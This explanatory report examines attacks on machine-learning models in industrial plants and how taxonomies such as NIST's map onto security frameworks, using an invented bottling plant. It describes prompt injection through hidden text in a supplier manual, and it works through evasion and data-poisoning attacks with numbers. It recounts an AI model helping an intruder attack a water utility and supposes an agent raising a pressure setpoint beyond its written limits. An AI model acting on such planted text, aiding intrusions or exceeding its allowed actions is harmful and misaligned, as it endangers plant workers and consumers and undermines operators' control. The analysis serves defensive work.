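# Taxonomies of attacks on AI in industrial plants and their fit with cybersecurity frameworks

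## Industrial control, AI in the plant, and what a taxonomy is for

Factories, power stations and waterworks increasingly use machine-learning models, which are trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule. These models inspect products, predict machine failures, detect abnormal behaviour and advise control-room operators. An attacker can use them to harm the plant by feeding them misleading inputs, corrupting their training data, or hiding instructions in text they process. Security researchers have built taxonomies that sort these attacks into classes. Industrial security has its own standards and threat catalogues, many of them older than the models they now have to cover.

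How well attack taxonomies fit with cybersecurity frameworks matters to any operator (the organisation that owns or runs a plant) that already follows an industrial standard and wants to know what it doesn't cover. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a main official reference. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven partner bodies from six countries, and they concede in it that current international AI standards mostly address office IT.

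### How a plant is controlled

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives examples ranging from building automation to systems that open doors for badge-holders. An industrial control system (ICS) is OT that runs an industrial process, and it includes controllers, sensors, networks and operator stations.

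The basic unit of such a system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the engineers want, and works out a command for an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures again. The cycle can take a few milliseconds or a few minutes, depending on the process. Loops can also be nested, with the result of one determining the setpoint of another, so a wrong value in a higher loop affects the loops below it.

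The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that directly drives valves, motors and other equipment. Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) brings readings from scattered sites, such as the pumping stations of a water network, into one control centre. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates production at a single location, such as a refinery. Control-room operators follow the process and adjust setpoints on screens called human-machine interfaces (HMIs). A database called a historian stores the plant's process measurements over time, which makes it an obvious source of training data for a model.

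Some dangerous processes have a further layer, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in one does not disable the other.

### Why plants put safety and uptime first

In an ordinary IT system, the main concerns are the confidentiality and integrity of data. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, and confidentiality last. Practitioners often shorten this to "availability first", which overlooks integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly changed the data or software. An attack on a model typically leaves every machine running but makes one output wrong. Attackers have also targeted integrity in incidents that did not involve AI. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target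 U.S. Industrial Control Systems* reports an April 2026 CISA warning that intruders had tampered with PLC project files and the data on HMI and SCADA displays, disrupting operations and causing financial losses.

Availability ranks so high because many processes run continuously. Restarting a computer is routine in an office, but in a plant it can halt production, so operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Staff also cannot run a plant by hand for long. The IT Nerd (2026), a technology blog, cites in *New report urges stronger OT security* a survey from the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure was relayed by a coalition that lobbies for more OT security funding, and it relies on organisations' assessments of themselves, so it is better treated as a sign of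 the problem than as a measurement.

The same concern slows patching. Both the vendor and the operator have to test an update, which then waits for a planned stop to be installed. Some equipment needs to be revalidated afterwards. Some runs an operating system its maker no longer supports, and in some plants the vendor's contract rules out third-party security software. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT, and many of the older devices lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. A learned model that affects production faces the same delays. If somebody publishes a new way to fool it, the operator may need weeks to test and install a retrained version.

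### The Purdue levels and the AI at each

Engineers usually describe a plant's layers with the Purdue model. According to *Building a Resilient World*, by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published the model in 1992. The six network levels came later, according to SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*. The joint guidance uses the version in Santander Pelaez's *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (2023), which places the OT/IT boundary between levels 3 and 4. The table pairs typical equipment at each level with the AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC give as examples.

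| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | "Quality control": early signs of equipment anomalies in SCADA or DCS data |
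| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Failure prediction from historian data; recommendations to control-room operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office workstations, email, billing | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The label "quality control" at level 2 is misleading for readers from manufacturing, because it refers to the health of the equipment. The table has no entry for cameras that inspect products. The agencies give examples rather than a complete list, so the omission is not evidence that such cameras are rare, but it leaves a common factory use of AI without an assigned level.

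The division between predictive models below and language models above may not last. DCS and SCADA products now come with AI for process control, as Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes, and well-meaning employees put control-system problems to public chatbots, passing plant data out and bringing advice back. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency also sees growing use of AI in OT, which creates new attack surfaces. The same article notes a change in terms that may confuse readers of later US documents. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies are supposed to write "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.

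The levels also guide segmentation, the division of a network into parts with controlled traffic between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. Actual networks can fall far short of this. Santander Pelaez searched the internet in 2023 and found 499 HMIs open to anyone, almost half of them through remote-access software with no authentication, along with 25,234 exposed devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none and shared a network with other systems. A Purdue level therefore indicates what a piece of equipment does but is a poor guide to who can reach it.

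### The bottling plant and its four test cases

To try every framework on the same attacks, this report uses an invented plant that fills glass bottles with carbonated fruit drinks. A carbonator dissolves carbon dioxide in the drink under pressure, a filler and a capper fill and close the bottles, and a pasteuriser heats them. An ammonia system provides refrigeration. PLCs control the machines, a SCADA system supervises the line, and a historian stores the measurements. A separate safety system shuts off the gas if the carbonator's pressure exceeds a fixed limit. The plant also uses four machine-learning models.

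In the **inspection case**, a camera photographs each empty bottle, and a model on a level 1 computer decides whether a PLC should push the bottle off the belt. The attacker, perhaps a glass supplier trying to get rid of a bad batch, puts a small sticker or a patch of coating on cracked bottles so that the model passes them as sound. The attack doesn't require network access or a stolen password. A cracked bottle that passes inspection may burst under pressure in the filler, or later in a customer's hand.

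The **maintenance case** takes place at level 3. A model predicts failures of the ammonia compressor from vibration and temperature records in the historian, and engineers retrain it every month on the newest data. An attacker with write access to the historian inserts false records that show a healthy machine with the signs of a worn bearing. These records have no effect until the next retraining, after which the model treats those signs as normal. When a bearing does wear out, the model gives no warning. The compressor fails, the line stops, and in a bad case ammonia leaks.

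The joint guidance includes a worked example of this kind of model, meant to detect failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk CISA and ASD's ACSC list for a faulty prediction is that staff might replace equipment too early, which costs money. The maintenance case is about the opposite mistake, keeping equipment in service too long.

The **detector case** concerns an anomaly detector, a model that raises an alarm when process or network data depart from normal, working on SCADA data at level 2. It predicts each minute's pasteuriser temperature from the minute before and raises an alarm when the prediction x̂ and the actual reading x differ by more than 0.5 °C, that is, when |x − x̂| > 0.5 °C. An attacker who controls the pasteuriser's PLC lowers the temperature by 0.1 °C a minute. Each step is well below the threshold, but after an hour the pasteuriser is running 6 °C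 too cold. Yeast can then survive in the drink, ferment it and burst the bottles.

The attacker here changes process values but not the detector's software. A conventional alarm set 3 °C below the setpoint would catch this drift after half an hour. The attack therefore works best where the operator relies on the model, or where the attacker also falsifies the readings the alarm uses.

In the **assistant case**, a language model on the business network answers questions from manuals and maintenance notes. It can also propose setpoint changes, which a control-room operator accepts or rejects. An attacker hides a line of white text on a white page of a supplier's manual, instructing any assistant to recommend a higher carbonator pressure. The attacker can do this without access to the plant, perhaps by altering the manual on the supplier's own website. If the operator accepts the proposal, the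 PLC executes it like any legitimate change. Bottles may burst in the filler, or the safety system may shut off the gas and stop production.

This last case is also hard to place on the Purdue diagram, because the model is at level 4 and the new setpoint takes effect at level 1. A firewall of the kind NIST recommends would block a direct connection between the two levels, but the model can still affect level 1 through the person who approves its proposal.

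### Four kinds of framework

A **taxonomy** is a way of sorting attacks into classes. If we sort by mechanism, the maintenance case is poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the model later behaves wrongly. The inspection and detector cases are both evasion, in which an attacker changes a model's input at the time of use so that its output is wrong. The assistant case is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. Sorting is useful because attacks in the same class have features in common, so an engineer who knows that the cracked bottle and the cold pasteuriser are both cases of evasion can look for defences against both in the same body of research.

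But a taxonomist could also sort attacks by what the attacker has to reach. These two would then fall into different categories, since one needs a sticker and the other needs control of a PLC. The second sorting is more helpful to an engineer deciding where to put locks and firewalls.

A **threat model** describes who may attack what, and how. NIST lists potential attackers on OT in general, from hostile governments to disgruntled employees. A usable threat model for the maintenance case would be narrower, describing a contractor with a historian account, a grudge against the plant, and enough knowledge of compressors to write believable false records.

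A **control standard** lists security measures to put in place. ("Control" here means a security measure and is unrelated to control loops.) One example is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which an appendix to the OT guide adapts to plants. Many of the controls apply to OT unchanged, but others need to be reinterpreted or replaced, for instance where a device has too little memory for the security software.

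A **management framework** organises the work. NIST's Risk Management Framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. An operator could follow all seven carefully and still never consider poisoning if nobody on the team had heard of it.

One document can belong to several of these kinds. NIST's OT guide, for example, contains threat sources, a control catalogue and advice on the Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened work on a new revision of the guide in January.

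### Direct, partial and no match

Each framework gets one of three grades for each test case. The match is **direct** if the framework names both the manipulation of the model and a countermeasure. It is **partial** if the framework covers only the attacker's way in or the effect. There is **no match** if it covers neither.

In the maintenance case, a standard is a direct match if it names the poisoning of training data and requires engineers to check new data against an independent record before retraining. A standard that restricts write access to the historian addresses only the attacker's means of access, and one that requires protection against a failed compressor addresses only the effect. Both are partial matches, though either might stop the damage. A framework that names the manipulation but offers no defence against it is at most a partial match.

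These grades measure what a document covers, not how well its measures work. An operator with a partial match and strict access rules may be safer than one with a direct match whose countermeasure fails in practice. The grades also suit control standards better than other kinds of document. A management framework leaves the choice of measures to its users, so a low grade is weaker evidence of a flaw.

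Matches are hardest to judge when the wording is broad. The risk table of CISA and ASD's ACSC warns that AI data, models and deployment software "can be manipulated to cause incorrect outcomes". This clearly covers the maintenance case. In the inspection case, however, the attacker alters only a bottle and leaves the plant's stored data, model and software unchanged. A stricter reading, which excludes this case, is more useful to an operator because a warning about software gives little help in defending against a sticker. A direct match therefore requires a document to name the mechanism or describe it unambiguously.

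## Attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and failures without an attacker

In all four test cases, someone manipulates one of the plant's own models. In two prominent cases from 2026, intruders instead used AI to help them attack ordinary industrial equipment. Models can also fail without an attacker. Operators need to distinguish these situations because they call for different countermeasures. For example, patching a PLC doesn't protect a camera model from a sticker on a bottle, nor does training that model better stop an intruder from guessing a password.

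### Where the categories come from

US officials use three categories, which became widely known through guidelines that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published for infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. CISA had already set out a preliminary version in December 2023 for the federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

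In an **attack using AI**, somebody uses AI to automate, enhance, plan or scale a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure. CISA's example is social engineering, where AI helps trick people into revealing sensitive information. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that summarised the guidelines, also mentions automated physical attacks. An **attack on AI** ("attacks targeting AI systems" in the official wording) targets an AI system that supports the infrastructure, and the attacker may manipulate that system into doing harm. A **failure in AI design and implementation** is a deficiency in how people planned, built or ran an AI system, which makes the system malfunction or behave in unintended, harmful ways.

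DHS has since extended this scheme. CISA kept the three categories in its August 2024 risk assessment template and asked agencies to link countermeasures to particular uses of AI. In November 2024, DHS published a framework that divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators, as Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes.

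NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI in three focus areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, so it roughly corresponds to attacks on AI, and Thwart corresponds to attacks using AI. Defend covers the use of AI for cyber defence, which has no counterpart among the DHS categories. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives load balancing on power grids as one of NIST's examples of AI to secure, and notes that the areas overlap. The bottling plant's anomaly detector is an example of this overlap, since it is a means of defence that an attacker can fool.

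None of NIST's three areas is specifically about failures without an attacker. A second NIST project, a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, may suit them better. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) explicitly includes OT and industrial control systems in the profile and mentions safety and reliability alongside security. Both projects are unfinished. The cybersecurity draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and its editors were still discussing changes in April (NIST, *Discussion Essay*, 2026). For now, the DHS scheme is more useful for sorting incidents because it includes accidents.

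### The Monterrey intrusion and the Siemens warning

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial networks, puts the number of government organisations at eleven. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of materials from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the part concerning the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

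According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used commercial models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote, tested and improved the attack tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. After breaching the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant and the office. Although the attacker had given it no information about industrial systems, Claude flagged the gateway as a possible route to the utility's control systems.

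The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude researched the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default and victim-specific passwords, and ran a large automated guessing attack. Every attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment.

Every password tried on the path into OT failed, so Dragos's claim that AI helped to develop a "viable" path seems too strong. There is better evidence that AI sped up the attacker's work. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules built on publicly known techniques. A second tool, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a production-grade one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of development to hours, though this is an expert judgement and not a measured comparison with human attackers.

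Dragos found no new capability specific to industrial systems, and it does not currently see AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to buy more visibility and detection deserves some caution. Its finding that the techniques were ordinary is easier to trust, because a more alarming finding would probably have helped sales more.

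The NSA and four other US agencies warn in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory of 19 August 2026, that attackers are using AI to write scripts that exploit these widely used industrial controllers. The attackers find exposed controllers through internet scanning services. Their Python scripts use snap7, an open-source library for communicating with the PLCs, and the attackers disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration data and program.

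Food and agriculture is among the sectors the attackers target most, so the threat is relevant to a bottling plant. The affected models also include safety controllers. If the plant's gas shut-off ran on one of these and the operator had left it exposed, an attacker could interfere with the system meant to stop the carbonator from bursting.

The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring their targets and testing tools so that they can cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory contains no count of affected plants and no explanation of how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, so readers cannot check that claim. The advice would be sound even if AI had played no role.

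That advice includes making an inventory of controllers, patching them, taking them off the internet, setting passwords and watching for unexpected write commands. It would apply equally to scripts that a person wrote. Existing industrial frameworks therefore largely cover attacks using AI, since the target is still a PLC and the same measures still protect it. Timing is a bigger problem, because a plant that can install updates only during a planned stop is at greater risk if attackers need hours instead of weeks to write a working exploit.

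### Cases that cross the boundaries

One incident can fall into two of the DHS categories, because "using AI" describes the attacker's tool and "targeting AI" describes the target. If an intruder broke into the bottling plant with the kind of AI help the Monterrey attacker had, and then inserted the false compressor records from the maintenance case into the historian, the break-in would be an attack using AI and the poisoning would be an attack on AI.

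A database that allows only one label per incident would lose half of this information, so it is better to label each step separately. The intruder's use of AI does not affect how a framework is graded. A standard that would have stopped only the break-in still partially matches the maintenance case.

The boundary between attack and failure is harder to draw. A model can lose accuracy over time because the plant changes and new data no longer resemble its training data, which engineers call drift. Suppose the historian shows the compressor's normal vibration rising from 2.0 to 2.6 mm/s over six months. The increase could be real, perhaps because the machine now runs at a higher speed. It could also come from a contractor who adds another 0.1 mm/s to the records each month so that the model will learn to treat the signs of a worn bearing as normal.

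If both explanations predict the same records, the records can't help us choose between them. In Bayesian terms, with D standing for the records,

P(poisoning | D) / P(drift | D) = [P(D | poisoning) / P(D | drift)] × [P(poisoning) / P(drift)].

If the two explanations predict D equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A clumsy attacker might produce a suspiciously smooth increase, but a careful one can imitate real fluctuations.

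Mistaking drift for poisoning, or poisoning for drift, can do harm because the remedies conflict. The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which completes the attack if that data has been poisoned. Going back to an older model would undo the poisoning, but the older model will be out of date if the process really has changed.

Engineers therefore need evidence from outside the historian, such as a reading from a portable vibration meter held against the compressor. A reading of 2.6 would show that the machine has changed, while 2.0 would show that the records are wrong. A faulty sensor could also have caused the error, so somebody would still have to check who had written to the historian. One of the sector risk assessments that GAO reviewed recommends tracking the data sources that feed a model, which would make this check much easier.

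An agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the plant upgrades its assistant so that it can change setpoints directly, but gives it written instructions to do so only for cleaning cycles. During a rush order, the agent raises the carbonator pressure. Under the DHS scheme, this is a failure in design and implementation. According to the trade publication Security Intelligence, the DHS guidelines include autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability among their examples of such failures.

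The plant's control logs might look the same if the agent had followed a hidden instruction in a supplier's manual. To tell the difference, investigators would need the text the agent had read. Even that might not be enough, because if the manual openly recommends a dangerous pressure, the cause could be a misprint or sabotage, and the agent would behave the same way in both cases.

The distinction matters less for prevention than for what the operator has to do afterwards. A PLC that rejects pressures above a safe limit protects the plant from the agent's own mistake, the misprint and the sabotage. After an attack, however, the operator also has to find anything else the attacker may have changed.

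The Monterrey intrusion raises a related problem, because it is clearly an attack using AI but the attacker may not have intended all of it. The attacker had shown no prior interest in OT, and it was Claude that singled out the industrial gateway. However, the attacker had asked for a broad search of the network, and investigating an interesting server arguably falls within that request.

### How often attackers target industrial models

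There is little basis for an estimate. US agencies had to assess AI risks in 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector by January 2024, and only one of the 17 resulting assessments gave the likelihood of the risks it described. The agencies had 90 days, and the official template didn't include likelihoods. CISA officials also told GAO that historical data was limited. GAO recommended that DHS improve its guidance, which DHS planned to do by March 2025. By February 2026, according to GAO, DHS had pushed the expected date back to March 2027, after the government paused a wider infrastructure security policy for review.

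Incident databases can't easily fill this gap. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and the monitor's explanation for including the case refers to a news article. Such a source could miss attacks that the press never reported. The entry also concerns an attack using AI, so a count of AI incidents at water utilities would include Monterrey even though the known target there was a password-protected gateway, not a model.

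Finding no confirmed attack on a deployed industrial model in a database of this kind would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because all four test cases could pass for ordinary accidents. A burst bottle suggests bad glass, and the sticker may be lost among the fragments. A missed bearing failure looks like an inaccurate model, fermentation looks like poor hygiene, and a dangerous setpoint looks like a control-room operator's error. The Monterrey investigators had the attacker's own scripts, but a glass supplier who used stickers would leave no comparable evidence.

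The attack rate that can be inferred from an empty public record depends heavily on detection. Suppose 1,000 plants use such models, each has a probability p of being attacked in a given year, and each attack has a probability q of becoming public. If the attacks are independent, the expected number of public cases is 1,000pq, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−1000pq), which drops below 5% once the expected number exceeds three. If every attack became public, an empty record would therefore suggest that p was at most about 0.3%, or three plants a year. If only one attack in 50 became public, the same record would be compatible with a p of up to 15%, or 150 plants a year.

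q also depends on the damage. Investigators will examine an ammonia leak but may not examine a few spoiled crates, so a lack of recorded attacks is better evidence against spectacular attacks than against minor ones. Operators can raise q by keeping camera images, a copy of each training set, the detector's predictions and the documents their assistant has read. Many plants would start with a low q because, according to NIST, a lot of older OT equipment doesn't log its own errors.

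## How general AI security taxonomies divide attacks

Even if the bottling plant had kept its camera images, training sets and documents, investigators would still need an agreed vocabulary to describe what they found in them. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies attacks exploiting the statistical, data-based nature of learned models.

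NIST plans to update the report as attacks develop, but its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' March 2025 edition lists no newer one. The page reports an error on page x, which contains part of the report's index of attacks. Vassilev has presented this index as a way to help build compliance-checking products, so anyone who copies its codes into an audit should check the correction first.

### The five axes

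NIST sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Systems are either predictive, assigning a category or a number to their input, or generative, producing content such as text. Predictive models still dominate industrial applications, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Three of the bottling plant's four models are predictive.

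The attacker's goal can be an availability breakdown (others lose timely and reliable access to the model), an integrity violation (the model's outputs suit the attacker) or a privacy compromise (restricted information about the model or its data leaks). With generative AI, the goal can also be misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions the owner has placed on the system.

Capability means what the attacker can access or control. For predictive AI, the report lists six items. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs the model receives in use, which NIST calls "testing data control". The fifth is query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs and see the results. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can insert training examples but can't choose their labels. For generative AI there is also resource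 control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read.

Taxonomies also divide attacks by how much the attacker knows. A **white-box** attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. A **black-box** attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it. A **gray-box** attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks, which require strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

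*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes one of the earliest structured taxonomies, published by Pitropakis and colleagues in 2019. Its first phase, preparation, covered the attacker's access to the model's internals, and its second, manifestation, covered the form of the attack, including whether it was poisoning or evasion. NIST's separate axis for capability is an improvement for plants, because a contractor who knows everything about the compressor model may still be unable to write to the data historian.

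Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers and networks that run AI to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude failures that no attacker caused. Their taxonomy therefore covers only one of the three DHS categories, attacks on AI.

### Evasion

Let f be the model, x the original input and d the attacker's change to it. An evasion attacker looks for a d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

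Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can make, perhaps because a person would notice anything bigger. In a targeted attack, f(x + d) also has to be one particular wrong answer.

Suppose the inspection model reduces each photograph to two features between 0 and 1, the contrast of lines in the glass (x₁) and its brightness (x₂). It computes a score, s(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1, and rejects the bottle if the score is positive. A cracked bottle with x = (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the PLC pushes it off the belt.

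If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the best attack lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. The score then falls by 3ε + ε = 4ε, so an ε of 0.1 brings it to zero. With ε = 0.11, the bottle's features become (0.49, 0.51), its score is −0.04 and it passes. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for deep networks, likewise moves each input in the direction that helps the attacker.

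Small changes add up when a model has many inputs. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs, each weighted 1 or −1, changing every input by 0.0004 could cancel a score of 0.4.

A sticker is "small" in a different sense because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Researchers use several measures of size, including the largest change to any one input value (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs (ℓ2) and the number of values changed (ℓ0). Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes the most likely prediction under random noise, gives provable protection against changes that are small in the ℓ2 sense. That guarantee may be of little use against a sticker, so an operator offered a "certified" camera model should ask which measure the certificate uses.

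The calculation above used the model's weights, so it was a white-box attack. A black-box attacker who can see scores could estimate the weights instead. For example, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, so its weight must be 3. An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" has to search for the boundary between them, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The glass supplier would have to send a bottle down someone else's belt for each query, so it may be easier to train a substitute model on photographs of sound and cracked bottles, attack that, and hope that the attack transfers. This can work because different models often learn overlapping boundaries.

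Real attackers often use much simpler methods than solving an optimisation problem. In a study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The optimisation formula is better as a test for defenders than as a description of what attackers do.

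### Poisoning and backdoors

Unlike evasion, poisoning can make a model fail on honest inputs. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters. Data poisoning is a problem on two levels:

choose P to maximise A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the legitimate training data, P is the attacker's records, and θ is the model's parameters. L is the model's error on both sets of data together, and θ*(P) denotes the parameters that training produces. A measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. The attacker can't set θ directly, so they have to work out which parameters the victim's training will produce for each possible P.

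A compressor model might use one feature, vibration, and give a warning above a threshold t. Training averages the healthy records and the worn-bearing records separately, then sets t halfway between the two averages. These averages are θ, and they minimise the total squared distance from each record to the average of its class. If 90 healthy records average 2.0 mm/s and the worn ones average 6.0 mm/s, t is 4.0 mm/s.

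The attacker wants a worn bearing at 4.4 mm/s to pass without a warning. For t to reach 4.4, the healthy average has to rise to 2.8. If the attacker adds k records labelled "healthy" that all read 6.0, the average becomes (180 + 6k)/(90 + k), which reaches 2.8 with 23 false records. With false readings of 5.0, which look less suspicious, the attacker needs 33 records. A simple search for outliers would probably catch either set, because the genuine readings lie near 2.0. A more patient attacker would spread the change over several retrainings.

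Poisoning that degrades a model on all its inputs is an availability attack, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class.

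A backdoor is easy to confuse with evasion, since either could explain why a cracked bottle with a sticker passes inspection. In evasion, the sticker exploits a weakness the model already had, while in a backdoor attack, somebody has trained the model to respond to that sticker. Engineers could show the bottle to a second model trained on trusted images. If that model also passes it, evasion is more likely, because a planted trigger should have no effect on an unpoisoned model. If the second model rejects the bottle, the result is largely inconclusive, since evasion doesn't always transfer between models. Training a new model on clean data removes a backdoor but may leave the weakness to evasion in place.

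Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they cite are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from data that outsiders could supply. Monthly retraining gives the attacker in the maintenance case a similar but slower way to poison the model.

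Vassilev and colleagues also describe a proposed attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. While engineers retrain such a detector to keep up with drift, an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector later misses real attacks. They class this as availability poisoning, but it arguably fits their definition of an integrity violation better, because the detector keeps running and gives the answer the attacker wants.

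### Extraction, inference and inversion

In **model extraction**, an attacker learns a model's parameters or architecture by querying it. Three queries are enough for the linear inspection model if the attacker can choose the features and see the scores. The input (0, 0) scores −1, which is the constant. The input (1, 0) scores 2 and (0, 1) scores −2, so the weights are 3 and −1. Neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible, so attackers build a model that performs about as well instead. Extraction is often a step towards evasion, because it gives a black-box attacker some of the knowledge a white-box attacker has. Copying the model file from an engineer's laptop would have the same effect, but it counts as ordinary theft rather than model extraction.

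**Membership inference** tests whether a particular record was in the training set. A common method checks whether the model's error on that record is lower than its average training error, since models tend to do better on examples they have seen. In **model inversion**, the attacker needs no starting record and constructs an input that the model strongly associates with a class. The result is a typical member of the class, not an actual training example. Recovering actual examples is called data reconstruction.

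These attacks matter most where training data describe people. Few would care whether a certain vibration reading was in the compressor's training set. Property inference, which recovers a general fact about the training data, is a more plausible concern for the bottling plant. If the training photographs reflect normal production, a competitor could learn the defect rate from the share that show cracked bottles.

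### Supply-chain compromise

A supply-chain compromise is an attack through something the victim obtains from others, such as a dataset, a software library or a ready-made model. For instance, a vendor's vision model could arrive with a backdoor, and researchers have found that backdoors in pre-trained generative models can survive further training by the customer. NIST's index gives supply-chain attacks a top-level code beside availability, integrity and privacy, although those three categories describe the attacker's goal and this one describes how the attack gets in.

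The hidden text in the assistant case also comes from a supplier, but the model reads it during use, so NIST would classify it as indirect prompt injection, which relies on resource control. If the plant instead trained its assistant on the same manual, the hidden text could count as data poisoning.

### Sorting by method in the Japanese guide

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, objects mainly to overlaps of this kind. It notes that NIST's index gives model poisoning three different codes, and that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives. The guide classifies attacks only by technical method.

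To build these classes, they collected attacks and impacts from existing frameworks, surveys and recent conference papers, and placed each attack on a diagram of a generic AI system. They then grouped similar attacks, and grouped the impacts by the component affected. Finally, they used the literature to link attacks to impacts. This gave eleven types of attack and eleven impacts. Five of the impacts affect confidentiality, five affect integrity, and only one, wasted computation, affects availability. This split is a poor fit for OT, where availability ranks above confidentiality.

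The links let an investigator work backwards from the damage. If the inspection model has passed a cracked bottle, the impact is "model malfunction", for which the guide's lookup table lists data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The table omits model poisoning here, although Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned models that misclassify chosen inputs. An investigator who relied on the table might never check whether somebody had tampered with the model file.

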